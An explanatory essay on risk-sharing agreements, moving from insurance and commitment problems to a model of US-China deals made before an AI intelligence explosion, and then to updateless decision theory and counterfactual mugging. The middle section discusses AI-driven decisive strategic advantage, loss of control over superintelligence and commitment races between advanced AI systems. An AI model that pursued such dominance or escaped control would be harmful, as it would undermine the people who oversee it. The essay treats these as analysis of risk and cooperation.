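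These studies show that insurers set prices as the theory predicts. They do not measure how much risk the contracts remove, which also depends on how many customers can afford to pay extra at the start. *Competitive Risk Sharing Contracts with One-Sided Commitment* (Krueger and Uhlig, 2005) shows that contracts could in principle remove anywhere from none to all of the risk. In its model, customers can leave for a rival at no cost after seeing their income, and how much insurance they get depends on how patient they are compared with the insurers.

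### Insuring against a test result

In 1994, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed applying the same idea to genetic testing by having people buy insurance against a bad result before they take the test. The policy pays out if the test finds the mutation, even if the person is still healthy. They can use the money to pay the higher price of health or life insurance, and insurers can be allowed to see the result.

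Suppose 1% of people carry a mutation that will cost each of them $100,000 in care or higher premiums. Insurance against the test result then costs $1,000. Buying it before the test is like the farmers signing before the toss. It also removes one reason to avoid the test, because a policyholder can learn the result without risking financial ruin.

The arrangement fails if people can test themselves in secret first. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 customers already know they carry the mutation. The other 990 will make about 9.9 claims, so the insurer should expect 19.9 claims in total and has to charge $1,990, almost double what it would charge if nobody knew in advance. Selling the test only with the policy would help, but not if people could get tested another way.

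Family history can also reveal too much before anyone takes a test. For the child of someone with Huntington's disease, who faces a 50% risk, a fairly priced policy paying $100,000 would cost $50,000, compared with around $10 for someone outside the family. The child can still insure against a bad test result, but it is too late to insure against having an affected parent. To cover both risks, someone would have had to buy the policy before the family knew about the disease.

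In 1995, another economist, John Cochrane, extended this approach to any change in health. Under his health insurance scheme, a customer whose health gets worse receives a lump sum that covers the increase in future premiums. A customer whose expected costs fall pays a lump sum out of an account set aside for that purpose.

In the example of the two-year contract, everyone would start with $1,500 in such an account. The next year, each healthy customer would pay out the $1,500 and buy insurance for $500, while each sick customer would receive $1,500 and buy insurance for $3,500. Each would pay a net $2,000 for the second year, the same as under the contract that customers could not be trusted to keep. The scheme needs as much money in advance as charging $2,500 at the start, but it leaves sick customers free to change insurers. It requires a measure of each person's health that neither customers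 nor insurers can manipulate.

### The costs of being bound

Freedom to change insurers matters because commitment can leave customers with little protection if their insurer treats them badly. In the two-year contract, sick customers pay $500 for insurance that would cost them $3,500 anywhere else, so they will tolerate a lot before they leave. Jia and Wu quote a warning from a 2011 paper by Pauly and colleagues that an insurer could exploit this by cutting the quality of its service once its sick customers were locked in. Service quality, such as how quickly the insurer answers the phone, is harder to fix in a long-term contract than price.

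Some people also leave for reasons unrelated to their health, such as losing a job. If they have paid $2,500 for the first year, they lose the $1,500 they paid towards the second. Suppose a fifth of customers leave for such reasons, and the healthy and the sick are equally likely to leave. The insurer then covers fewer people in the second year, and competition will bring the extra first-year charge down from $1,500 to $1,200. Those who stay pay $300 less for their protection, at the expense of those who leave. Customers who underestimate their chance of leaving will think the policy is a better deal than it is.

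Early signing also makes mistakes last longer. The example of the farmers' pool assumes that they know the odds but not who will be lucky. Suppose Bo believes that half of all years are wet, but old records that neither farmer has read show that only one in five is. On his own, he would have an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, so the pool lowers his expected utility by 1.094 a year. If the deal lasts one year, he can read the records and ask for better terms next time. If he has signed for twenty years, he can leave early only if Ada agrees.

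One compromise is a right to leave after a period of notice. If forecasts reach one season ahead and the notice period is two seasons, a farmer can't use a forecast to avoid a particular payment but can still leave a deal that was a mistake from the start. However, this right leaves the farmers without insurance against news about the long run. If the climate on Ada's slope slowly became worse for farming, Bo would give notice just when she needed the pool most.

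## Agreements made before an intelligence explosion

If the farmers miss their chance to pool this year, they can try again next year. But governments may soon face a one-time risk, a contest over advanced AI whose winner could control most of the world's resources. Forethought's March 2026 paper argues that rivals who want to share this risk must agree before they know who will win.

The outcome of the contest would depend on an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good, the statistician behind the theorem on free evidence, introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an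 AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They calculate that once AI does all the research, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months, if nothing else slows it down. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

A decisive strategic advantage is a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. An intelligence explosion could produce one because, as Ord notes, it would widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind.

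### Two powers and 10,000 units

In Forethought's central model, either the US or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will keep 1. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of the units it controls, so it values going from 1 unit to 10 as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

Let p be the probability that the US wins if there is no deal. Its expected utility is then 4p, because log 10,000 is 4 and log 1 is 0. Its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units, and China's is 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus from a deal is therefore

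S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

The formula leaves out the loser's single unit, which is too small to matter here.

| Chance that the US wins, p | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.8 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, each power values the contest at only 100 units, so a guaranteed 5,000 is worth fifty times as much. Both would accept an even split if p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, a deal is still possible, but the likely winner will demand more than half.

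These large numbers depend on how much the powers dislike risk. With the farmers' square-root utility, the surplus at even odds would be about 4,900 units instead of 9,800. If both powers were risk-neutral, there would be no surplus.

### Why the surplus shrinks

As the powers learn more about who is ahead, p will change, but they can't expect it to rise or fall on average. If they expected tomorrow's evidence to raise p from 0.5 to 0.6 on average, they should already put it at 0.6. If both powers have the same information and update by Bayes' rule, p is a martingale, which means that its expected future value always equals its present value.

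The surplus is also a concave function of p, which means that its graph bends downwards everywhere. Its second derivative is

S″(p) = −16 × (ln 10)² × [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))],

which is always negative. By Jensen's inequality, a change in p that is zero on average must therefore lower the expected surplus.

Suppose p is 0.8, and news will soon move it to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. The surplus is now 8,409 units. It will rise to 9,353 if p falls to 0.7 and drop to 6,016 if p rises to 0.9, for an average of 7,685. So the powers should expect the news to shrink the surplus, even though it might bring them closer to even odds. This is the Hirshleifer effect spread over time, as each piece of public news removes some of the risk the powers could have shared.

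### Who would rather wait

Forethought finds that if the powers always divide the surplus in the same way, the stronger power gains from delay and the weaker one does not, even though the weaker one might seem to have more reason to wait in the hope that its luck will change.

In the same example, suppose the powers split the surplus equally. If they sign today, the US gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they wait for the news, the US will get either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values the same as a guaranteed 6,091. China will get either 4,692 or 3,011, which it values the same as a guaranteed 3,759. The US would therefore rather wait, and China would rather sign today.

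China can solve this by offering the US better terms. Any side payment between about 302 and 452 units would leave both better off than waiting. A payment of 400, for example, would give the US 6,189 units and leave China with 3,811. Forethought concludes that both powers should want to sign early, whatever the odds.

However, a short delay hurts the powers less than the fall in the surplus suggests. The expected surplus drops by 724 units in this example, but if the powers are sure to sign after the news, they will still have 10,000 units to divide. Their combined loss from waiting is then only about 151 units, the amount they would give up to avoid uncertainty about the terms. The loss is large if the contest is settled before they sign, because one power then gets everything, whereas two powers that began with even odds could have agreed to take 5,000 units each.

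### If one power knows that it is ahead

The model assumes that both powers always agree on p. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that governments can count planes and missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, so rivals may judge the balance of power differently. If each power thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each will accept as little as 3,981 units, so they can still agree. If each thinks its chance is 95%, each will want at least 6,310, and no fixed division can satisfy both.

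Private knowledge causes a different problem. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first, so AI could take over much of their research without outsiders seeing it. Governments may also want to hide their capabilities. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews earlier models in which states keep their capabilities secret to get better terms, even when this makes war more likely.

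Suppose the odds look even to China, but the US may already know who will win. Like the cheating insurer, a US that knows the outcome will accept an even split only if it is going to lose, so its willingness to sign is evidence that China is ahead.

China can tolerate a lot of suspicion before it refuses. Let q again be the probability that the other side has looked. An even split raises China's utility by 3.699 if it would have lost the contest, and lowers it by 0.301 if it would have won. China gains if

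(1 − q) × 3.699 > 0.301,

which holds for any q below about 0.92. Like the homeowner in the fire insurance example, China holds out much longer than Bo.

But China may gain very little from signing. At q = 0.8, there is a treaty in only a fifth of the cases in which China needs one. China's position is then worth about 166 guaranteed units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 if the US were certain to be ignorant.

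Private information does less damage to a deal if it gives the US only a better estimate than China has of who will win. Suppose the US knows whether its chance of winning is 95% or 5%, while China considers the two equally likely. The US would sign in either case if it got 6,400 units, and China would much rather have the other 3,600 than take its chances. With the model's logarithmic utility, some fixed division can be acceptable to both powers until the better-informed one can be about 99.9% sure of the result. With square-root utility, the limit is about 86%.

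The cheating-insurer argument therefore applies fully only when one side is almost certain of winning. Such certainty may be hard to reach, because a government that knows what its own laboratories have still has to guess what its rival has. But an intelligence explosion could quickly make a government almost certain, and outsiders might not notice.

More capable AI would not necessarily solve the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that bargaining under private information fails because of the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability. A negotiator with a better AI adviser still has reason to hide a weak position.

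### Whether to inspect first

The powers could inspect each other's laboratories before signing. That would deal with the suspicion but also reveal who is ahead. If inspections moved the odds from even to 90% for one side, the surplus would fall from 9,800 units to 6,016. That loss could still be worth accepting if the powers would otherwise trust each other too little to sign. Agreeing on the division first and inspecting afterwards would be better.

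Inspections could also change how carefully the powers build AI. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams that could skimp on safety to finish first, and found that knowing more about each other's capabilities could increase the danger. In that model, the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck and found that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn they are close cut corners on safety. In their model, making capabilities public was more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead was very likely to decide the race.

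### Making the winner pay

A power that gains a decisive strategic advantage can ignore any treaty it has signed. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's newsletter summary of the paper, objected that stronger parties have often broken their agreements in the past.

Repetition, which can hold the farmers' pool together without a court, is no help against such a winner. If the powers held a fresh contest every year, the formula used for the farmers would need a discount factor of only

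(4 − 3.699) / (4 − 2) = 0.15.

If the contests repeat, even a very impatient winner would honor a risk-sharing deal, because otherwise it could lose the next contest with no insurance. But a decisive strategic advantage ends the contests. The winner will never need the loser's help, so it has no reason to honor the deal, however patient it is.

Forethought therefore suggests that the powers try to prevent either side from getting that far ahead. They could grow in proportion, watch each other, and retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences against nuclear weapons so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Forethought concedes that a power might secretly build what it needs to pull ahead.

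The powers could also limit the agreement to, say, 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But a power that is ahead at the review will demand better terms, and both may race to be ahead by then.

Advanced AI might make stronger commitments possible. Each power could give an AI system the means to punish breaches, including breaches by its own government, or the two could build a joint military force run by AI systems bound to enforce the treaty. Each would have to check that the systems worked as promised. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would succeed but is "more hopeful than not".

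Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the two countries could not credibly promise to share their best AI models, because either could secretly build a better one and hand over an inferior version. They propose a joint laboratory with the best researchers and the most computing power, whose models both countries could use. The countries would also split the computing power for running those models roughly equally. This arrangement protects them only as long as the joint laboratory stays ahead of any secret one.

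Some commenters on the forum version of Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), wanted a different agreement. One of them, OscarD, proposed that the US and China build a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and give each country some influence over its values. OscarD worried that two separate powers might threaten or fight each other long after dividing the resources. A joint system would avoid this and also solve the enforcement problem.

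Another commenter, MichaelDickens, replied that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. Rendall and colleagues also stress the danger that people could lose control of such a system. Forethought's model does not include an outcome in which both powers lose, and a treaty that only divided the winnings would not prevent that outcome.

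An agreement to stop might even be easier to enforce. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, where racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider losing control bad enough, each prefers to pause out of self-interest. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither state can be sure the race can be won. As with the division of resources, the agreement is easier to reach while the parties are still uncertain.

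### Deals about wealth and morality

Forethought also considers deals between individuals, who can enforce their contracts in court. Some of these deals concern how much wealth there will be. In one, Annie insures Bob against a future with few resources.

Risk-sharing deals made before an intelligence explosion may be hard to enforce if most of the wealth does not exist yet. If a government auctions the rights to other stars, people could stake money they have now and use their winnings to bid. If the government instead gives every citizen a share, most people's wealth will arrive as a windfall, and they would have to pledge it in advance. Courts in common-law countries generally do not enforce such pledges.

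People could also make deals that depend on the answers to moral questions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct and that, if it is, each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good as it otherwise could. Ava cares only about doing good, while Ben values resources equally either way. Each will have 50 units whatever the answer. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is not. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good she expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

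Ava can't do much better than this with one partner, because Ben has only 50 units to give. In a large market, she could sell everything she would own if the theory were false and multiply her expected impact by

100 / (0.1 × 100 + 0.9) = 9.2.

However much good the theory says she could do, the multiple can't exceed 10, because she is betting on something with a one-in-ten chance.

Ava and Ben also need a way to decide whether the theory is correct. Forethought suggests using an AI system that both people trust, with a question and a date that they agree on in advance. They would have to choose the system before they knew its answer.

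### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

The main objection to early agreements, according to Forethought, is that they could lead people to make huge decisions before they are wise enough. Someone might sell a claim on future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have now, and later realise what they could have done with it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about such investments and were struggling with very high inflation, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

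Forethought suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal before they sign it. It also suggests letting a court or an AI arbitrator cancel deals that were unwise given what people could have known at the time. A losing party always has a motive to describe its bad luck as a mistake. If the arbitrator believes this too readily, the agreement is no better than one that either party can cancel at will.

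A limit on how much people can stake avoids this problem. Forethought gives the example of 10% of a person's eventual share of future resources. In the model of the two powers, a winner who gave up 10% would keep 9,000 units and leave the loser with about 1,000. At even odds, this would make each power's position worth as much as about 3,000 guaranteed units, up from 100 with no deal and compared with 5,000 for an even split. As with the farmers' smaller transfers, a cautious agreement can provide most of the insurance. It also gives the winner less reason to break the treaty, since giving up 10% lowers its utility by 0.046, compared with 0.301 for an even split.

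Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on Forethought and finm's post, suggests that instead of fixing what they will exchange, the parties could agree on general principles and trust wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. This would protect them from terms that later turned out to be foolish. But by the time the principles were applied, everyone would know who had won, and the winner would have both a reason to read them narrowly and the power to insist on that reading.

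## Acting as though one had agreed in advance

Cotton-Barratt's proposal would work if the winner shared its resources without being forced to, because it would have agreed to share them before it knew it had won. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would do this, and they often debate the question using a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

A being called Omega, which never lies and can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks Ada for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $1,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Ada first hears of the game when Omega tells her that the coin has landed heads and asks for the money.

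The amounts come from Martín Soto, a decision theory researcher. If Ada is someone who would pay, she loses $100 half the time and gains $1,000 half the time, for an average gain of $450. If she is someone who would refuse, she gains and loses nothing. Before the toss, she would gladly have signed a contract to pay. But now that the coin has landed heads, paying would only make her $100 poorer.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) set the prize at $10,000, so being a payer is worth $4,950 on average. He specified that Ada has no chance to commit in advance and will never meet Omega again, so she can't justify paying as a way to keep a contract or protect her reputation.

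Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are sometimes wrong. If they are right with probability a, someone who pays gains 500a − 50 dollars on average and someone who refuses gains 500(1 − a), so paying is better if a is above 0.55.

Omega's honesty matters too, because a swindler could tell the same story without tossing a coin. A policy of paying gains $450 on average from an honest Omega and loses $100 to every swindler, so it is worthwhile only if at least 18% of the strangers who might offer this game are honest.

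An updateless agent is one that follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its information. A policy, written π, says what to do after each thing the agent might learn. The agent chooses the one that achieves

max over π of Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where P(w) is the probability it originally gave to each possible world w, and U(w, π) is its utility in that world if it follows the policy. An ordinary agent first updates its probabilities on what it has learned and then chooses the best action.

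The two methods usually give the same answer. An updateless farmer who hears a weather forecast still plants the crop that suits it, because "plant whatever suits the forecast" is the best policy. The methods can differ when the outcome in one world depends on what the agent would have done in another. In Omega's game, Ada's prize on tails depends on what she would do on heads.

### If Ada would sign anyway

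The farmers' pool has the same structure. Joining lowers Ada's utility by 2.094 on heads and raises it by 2.906 on tails. Suppose she is updateless and Bo can tell what her policy is before he signs.

| Ada's policy | What Bo does | Expected utility for each farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign whatever the coin shows | Signs | 7.906 |
| Sign only on tails | Refuses | 7.5 |

Ada chooses the first policy and keeps to it. If she peeks and sees heads, she still signs, and after the harvest she hands over 37.5 sacks. Bo has no reason to be suspicious, however often Ada looks. She can use what she saw for other purposes, such as hiring workers early. The farmers no longer need a court to enforce Ada's side of the deal, though they may still need one for Bo's.

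This result depends on Bo being able to recognise a cheat before he signs. An updateless Ada would still choose to cheat unless his chance of doing so is above about 0.72, the same threshold as for catching her peeking. Being updateless makes Ada stick to the policy that was best for her at the start, which may not be honest.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, includes a related puzzle in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a list of open problems. The puzzle concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If most players cooperate with others who reason as they do, and nobody can identify the few who reason differently, those few do better than the majority.

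The same can happen to farmers. Suppose 10% of them peek and sign only when the deal favors them, and the rest always sign. If farmers are paired at random, an honest farmer has an expected utility of 7.761 and a cheat has 8.808. The honest farmers still do better than the 7.5 they would have alone, so they keep dealing.

*“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) describes a case with no contract. A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before that, the poor person had resolved to give to the other if their positions were reversed, provided the other would have done the same. The post compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose the rules of society as if they did not know their own place in it. It also notes that the poor person may not be able to predict what the rich one would have done. Without that ability,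 the poor person cannot make the promise conditional, and a rich person who would never have given anything could still have received charity.

### A premium after a safe year

Omega's game looks like insurance because Ada gives up a little in one outcome to get a lot in the other. In 2009, readers of *Don't be pathologically mugged*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether the two are the same.

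One commenter imagined an insurer who knows that a certain house will not burn down in the coming year and asks its owner for $1,000. If the house had been going to burn, the insurer would have given the owner $300,000, but only if the owner was willing to pay $1,000 in every safe year. Unlike a cheating insurer with the same knowledge, this one would have paid. On average, the arrangement benefits any owner whose risk of fire is above one in 301.

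Another commenter objected that real insurers collect premiums before anyone knows what will happen and don't need to predict whether a customer would have paid. The first commenter replied that the important similarity is that people can't arrange to be insured only in the years when they need it, and had once imagined a man who suffers a disaster, then offers a month's premium to an insurance company where he has no policy, hoping it will pay out.

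Nesov answered that buying ordinary insurance doesn't require people to ignore what they know. A homeowner who buys a policy thinks there is a small chance of a fire, whereas Ada knows that she will get nothing from Omega. The first commenter said that people don't regret buying insurance when they later learn that the year was safe. A third replied that this is because buying it was the best choice given what they knew at the time, and that they would not have bought it if they had known the year would be safe. The third commenter took Nesov's point to be that counterfactual mugging is equivalent to insurance only for someone who doesn't update on the coin before choosing.

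Both deals satisfy the participation constraint before the outcome is known. Nesov was right that an ordinary insurer asks for the customer's agreement at that point, while Omega asks afterwards. The comparison with insurance explains why Ada would have wanted to be someone who pays, but it doesn't show that she should pay if she had no chance to decide beforehand.

Some people feel bound by deals they never made. A comment on Nesov's post imagines a company selling $100 lottery tickets with a single prize of $10,000. When only two tickets are left, it calls at a house whose owner is out. Bob, a friend, buys one on the owner's behalf, and it loses. Bob asks the owner for $100. Two people who replied thought the owner should pay, and one pointed out that the ticket had been worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others said that the owner also had a friendship to protect, and that Bob might have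 handed over a winning ticket to someone who would not have repaid him. Neither consideration applies in Omega's game.

### Insurance against never having existed

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, agrees that an agent should turn itself into one that pays Omega if it can do so early enough. But if the agent has never thought about the game before Omega tells it that it has lost the coin toss, Armstrong argues that it was lucky to avoid the commitment and gains nothing by acting as if it had made it.

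Armstrong then replaces the coin with a multiplication problem. Omega says that it is asking for money because 17 × 19 = 323, and that it would have paid out if the answer had been different. The agent may not immediately know whether the multiplication is right, and could commit to paying while it might still be on the winning side. Armstrong thinks it should obviously do the multiplication instead. After that, it has no more reason to pay than someone who knew the answer all along.

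An agent usually has time to commit before the toss, but in Armstrong's main example it never does. Omega tells the agent that there was a 50% chance that someone with completely different values would have been born in its place, and asks it to do something for those other values. The two possible agents might have made a deal beforehand, but neither existed then. From the first moment of its life, the agent knows which of them exists and can only lose by honouring the deal. Armstrong concludes that it is always too late to insure against never having existed.

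The farmers would have this problem if a single coin toss before they were born had decided whose land would always be good. Ada would have harvested 100 sacks every year of her life, so she would never have wanted to pool. Her parents could have agreed to pool on her behalf if they had known the toss was coming, just as a family can buy insurance against a genetic disease only before it knows it has the disease.

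Armstrong allows several exceptions:

- If someone simulated both possible agents before creating either, the simulations could have made a deal. An agent that isn't sure whether it is the simulation may then have reason to agree.
- If a large network of agents enforced such deals, it could be profitable to keep them.
- If every possible world is real, as the theory called modal realism holds, the agent that was never born here exists somewhere else. An agent that cares about what happens there could make a deal with it. This would be ordinary acausal trade, in which agents that can't affect each other cooperate by predicting what the other will do.

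In each case, the agent has something to gain after it exists. Armstrong's argument therefore counts only against the claim that an agent should pay because it would once have been fair or rational to agree.

### Whether the other outcome still matters

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) distinguishes four reasons for behaving like an updateless agent. One is that the agent committed itself to the best policy at its earliest opportunity. Another is that it cares about worlds that might have existed but don't. After seeing heads, Ada might pay because she committed last week to paying, or because she wants things to go well for the Ada who would have seen tails.

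Anthony DiGiovanni wrote in a discussion of his *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds "when the real world has its own problems to fix". He thinks ignoring information makes sense only when he expects doing so to help him in the future.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni bases his view on philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which holds that what is rational for a person now depends on what they know and want now. On this view, their earlier self is a separate decision-maker with whom they may need to coordinate. If Ada could have bound herself yesterday to pay today, she should have done so. But if she only intended to pay, that intention doesn't oblige her today, just as one person can't oblige others to follow a rule by announcing support for it.

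DiGiovanni illustrates this with a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is stranded in a desert, and a selfish driver will take him to the city only if the driver predicts that he will pay once he gets there. In the desert, the man would willingly wear a bomb that would go off if he didn't pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies by imagining that the man's mother, who values his life as much as he does, finds the two of them safely in the city, and the harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni thinks that the man, once in the city, has no reason to pay either.

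In a discussion under Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Dai replied that this view is puzzling. If only one world is real and Ada cares only about that one, today's Ada knows more than yesterday's about which world it is, so it seems strange that yesterday's Ada should want to overrule her. DiGiovanni answered that the two have different incentives because they know different things. The farmers' case supports him. Before seeing the coin, Ada wants Bo to sign, but after seeing heads she would rather he didn't, even though she cares about grain just as much as before.

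The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version of Omega's game. Omega asks Ada for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, then gives her $1,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. If she always pays, she gains $900 however the coin lands, and if she always refuses, she gains nothing. Ada can therefore want to be a payer even if she cares only about the real world. But this version lacks the sacrifice that makes the original game and the farmers' pool difficult, because always paying never leaves her worse off than always refusing.

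Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he still considers it better than any other specific approach he knows. One of his doubts is that the theory assumes agents' values don't change as they learn where they are, while the values of people who care especially about themselves or the world they find themselves in do change this way. Dai also doubts that people can commit their future selves just by declaring what they will do. He compares this to a child shouting at their future self to spend any fortune on comic books, when the adult will ignore the child. If his future self acts updatelessly, he expects it to do so because it thinks that is right.

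Nate Soares thinks that the man in the desert should pay even if he has never promised to. In *Notes on “Can you control the past”*, a set of comments addressed to Carlsmith, Soares argues that if the driver predicts accurately, a man who wouldn't pay never reaches the city and dies in the desert. People go wrong when they imagine that, by not paying, the man would be in the city with his $10,000.

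People often object that no real driver is a perfect predictor. Soares suggests dividing the problem into the cases where the driver predicted correctly and the cases where he didn't. Everyone agrees that the man should keep his money when the prediction was wrong, and on how to combine the two kinds of case, so any disagreement must be about what he should do when the prediction was correct. Soares accepts that critics can still deny that the man's location depends on what he does in the city.

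His argument doesn't carry over directly to Ada once she has seen heads. If she were someone who would refuse, Bo would not have signed, and she would keep all 100 sacks. The hitchhiker's alternative to paying is worse than paying, but Ada's is better. Imagining the alternative correctly gives her a reason to sign only if she still gives weight to tails, so she also has to be updateless about the coin.

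It is also hard to say what would have been true if a fixed way of deciding had produced a different decision. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to avoid this question by describing an agent that models the whole universe, including itself, as a program, but is unsure which program it is in and which policy it is following. The agent treats each possible action as evidence about both, so it acts as if its choice determined which universe it lives in. It doesn't have to imagine a known program giving a different output.

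### Deciding what to ignore

An updateless agent relies on the probabilities it started with, and these can be badly wrong. A comment on Nesov's post introduces No-mega, a being that rewards people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose it gives them $1,000. If Ada has a probability p of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega, paying is the better policy only if

450 × (1 − p) > 1,000 × p,

which means that p is below about 0.31. An Ada who began by thinking that No-mega was more common than this will refuse to pay Omega, even if she later learns that No-mega doesn't exist.

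She could avoid this mistake by updating on what she learns about No-mega while continuing to ignore the coin. Soto argues that the same problem then arises again, because she needs a method for deciding which information to use. If the method depends on everything she has learned, news that the coin has landed heads can influence it, and others can no longer rely on her. If it doesn't depend on what she has learned, she had to choose it in advance, when she knew less. Soto concludes that agents face a trade-off between the benefits of learning and those of having a policy that doesn't respond to what they learn.

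Suppose that before anyone reads the village's old weather records, they are equally likely to show that four years in five favour Ada or that four in five favour Bo. A farmer without a partner has an expected utility of 9 if the records are favourable and 6 if they are not, which averages 7.5. Pooling gives each farmer 7.906 in either case. So if Bo is updateless, he will stay in the pool even after reading that most years favour him, though he can still use the records to choose his crops.

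Bo can separate these two uses because he knew what the records might say. Soto gives a similar example in which someone expects to need a certain fact only for a television quiz, and so can plan to look it up for the quiz and ignore it otherwise. But people often don't know in advance what they might learn or how they might need to use it, so they can't write a rule for each piece of information.

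The trade-off can also make agents commit too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve if the other keeps going, and an opponent who knows this will keep going. So each has a reason to commit to driving straight before learning anything about the other, and if both do, they crash. Researchers call this a commitment race. Soto worries that advanced AI systems could end up in such a race, because even thinking about what an opponent might do can reveal information that makes an agent easier to exploit.

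*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a way for such agents to correct some of their mistakes. It distinguishes learning which of several known possibilities is true from becoming aware of a possibility the agent had never considered. An open-minded agent still ignores the first kind of information. When it becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what probabilities it should have started with and follows the policy that would have been best given those.

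An open-minded Bo would not leave the pool just because he owed grain, but he might leave if he discovered that Ada's land would soon be under a reservoir, a risk neither farmer had considered when they made their agreement. Still, he might be more inclined to look for such risks in years when he owed grain.

Other agents can exploit this openness too. *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates this with a game of Chicken in which the other driver can predict Alice's policy. Suppose she gets 10 if only the other driver swerves, 4 if only she does, and −20 if they crash. She plans to drive straight whatever happens, and a sensible opponent will predict this and swerve.

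Then she sees the other car drive straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. With these payoffs, driving straight is the better policy only if fewer than 20% of drivers are crazy. If she decides she should have assumed 30% from the start, she swerves. A sensible driver who expects this can drive straight to make her think of crazy drivers, and she will get 4 instead of 10.

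Alice can prevent this by returning to her original plan whenever changing it would let someone exploit her, but then she will crash into any driver who really is crazy. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best given everything it is now aware of. It recommends following that policy, even though others may sometimes exploit the agent. Soto thinks the trade-off remains, because the agent still has to use its current understanding to judge which commitments are safe.

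### Facts that an agent could work out

Armstrong's sum raises another difficulty because Ada can work out 17 × 19 just by thinking, which she can't do for how a covered coin landed. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that follows from what a person already knows and that they could settle by calculation alone.

Soto considers a version of Omega's game that depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. Someone who has never worked out the digit may think even and odd equally likely, so paying looks as good in advance as it does with a coin. Omega could cheat by choosing a digit it already knew would cost the player money. To show that it hasn't, it can ask the player for a random number before explaining the game and use that number to choose the digit.

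Ada and Bo could pool a risk that depended on such a digit, as long as neither had calculated it. But they couldn't lock the answer in a box as they could a coin, because either of them could calculate it in private. This is like the case where Ada could peek at a cost k. A sum like 17 × 19 takes a few seconds, so Bo should assume she has done it. The trillionth digit of pi takes far more computing, which might cost her more than she could gain by cheating. As computers improved, k would fall, and Bo would have less reason to sign unless Ada was updateless about arithmetic as well as coins.

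It is hard to say what that would mean. When Ada sees heads, she can still describe, without contradiction, a world in which the coin landed tails. But if she tries to describe a world in which 17 × 19 is 324, she could use ordinary arithmetic to derive any statement, so she has no clear way to work out what she would have gained there. A commenter on the post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* finds it unclear what picture of reality would make sense of such worlds, and points to a 2023 draft report in which Soto describes why they seem impossible.

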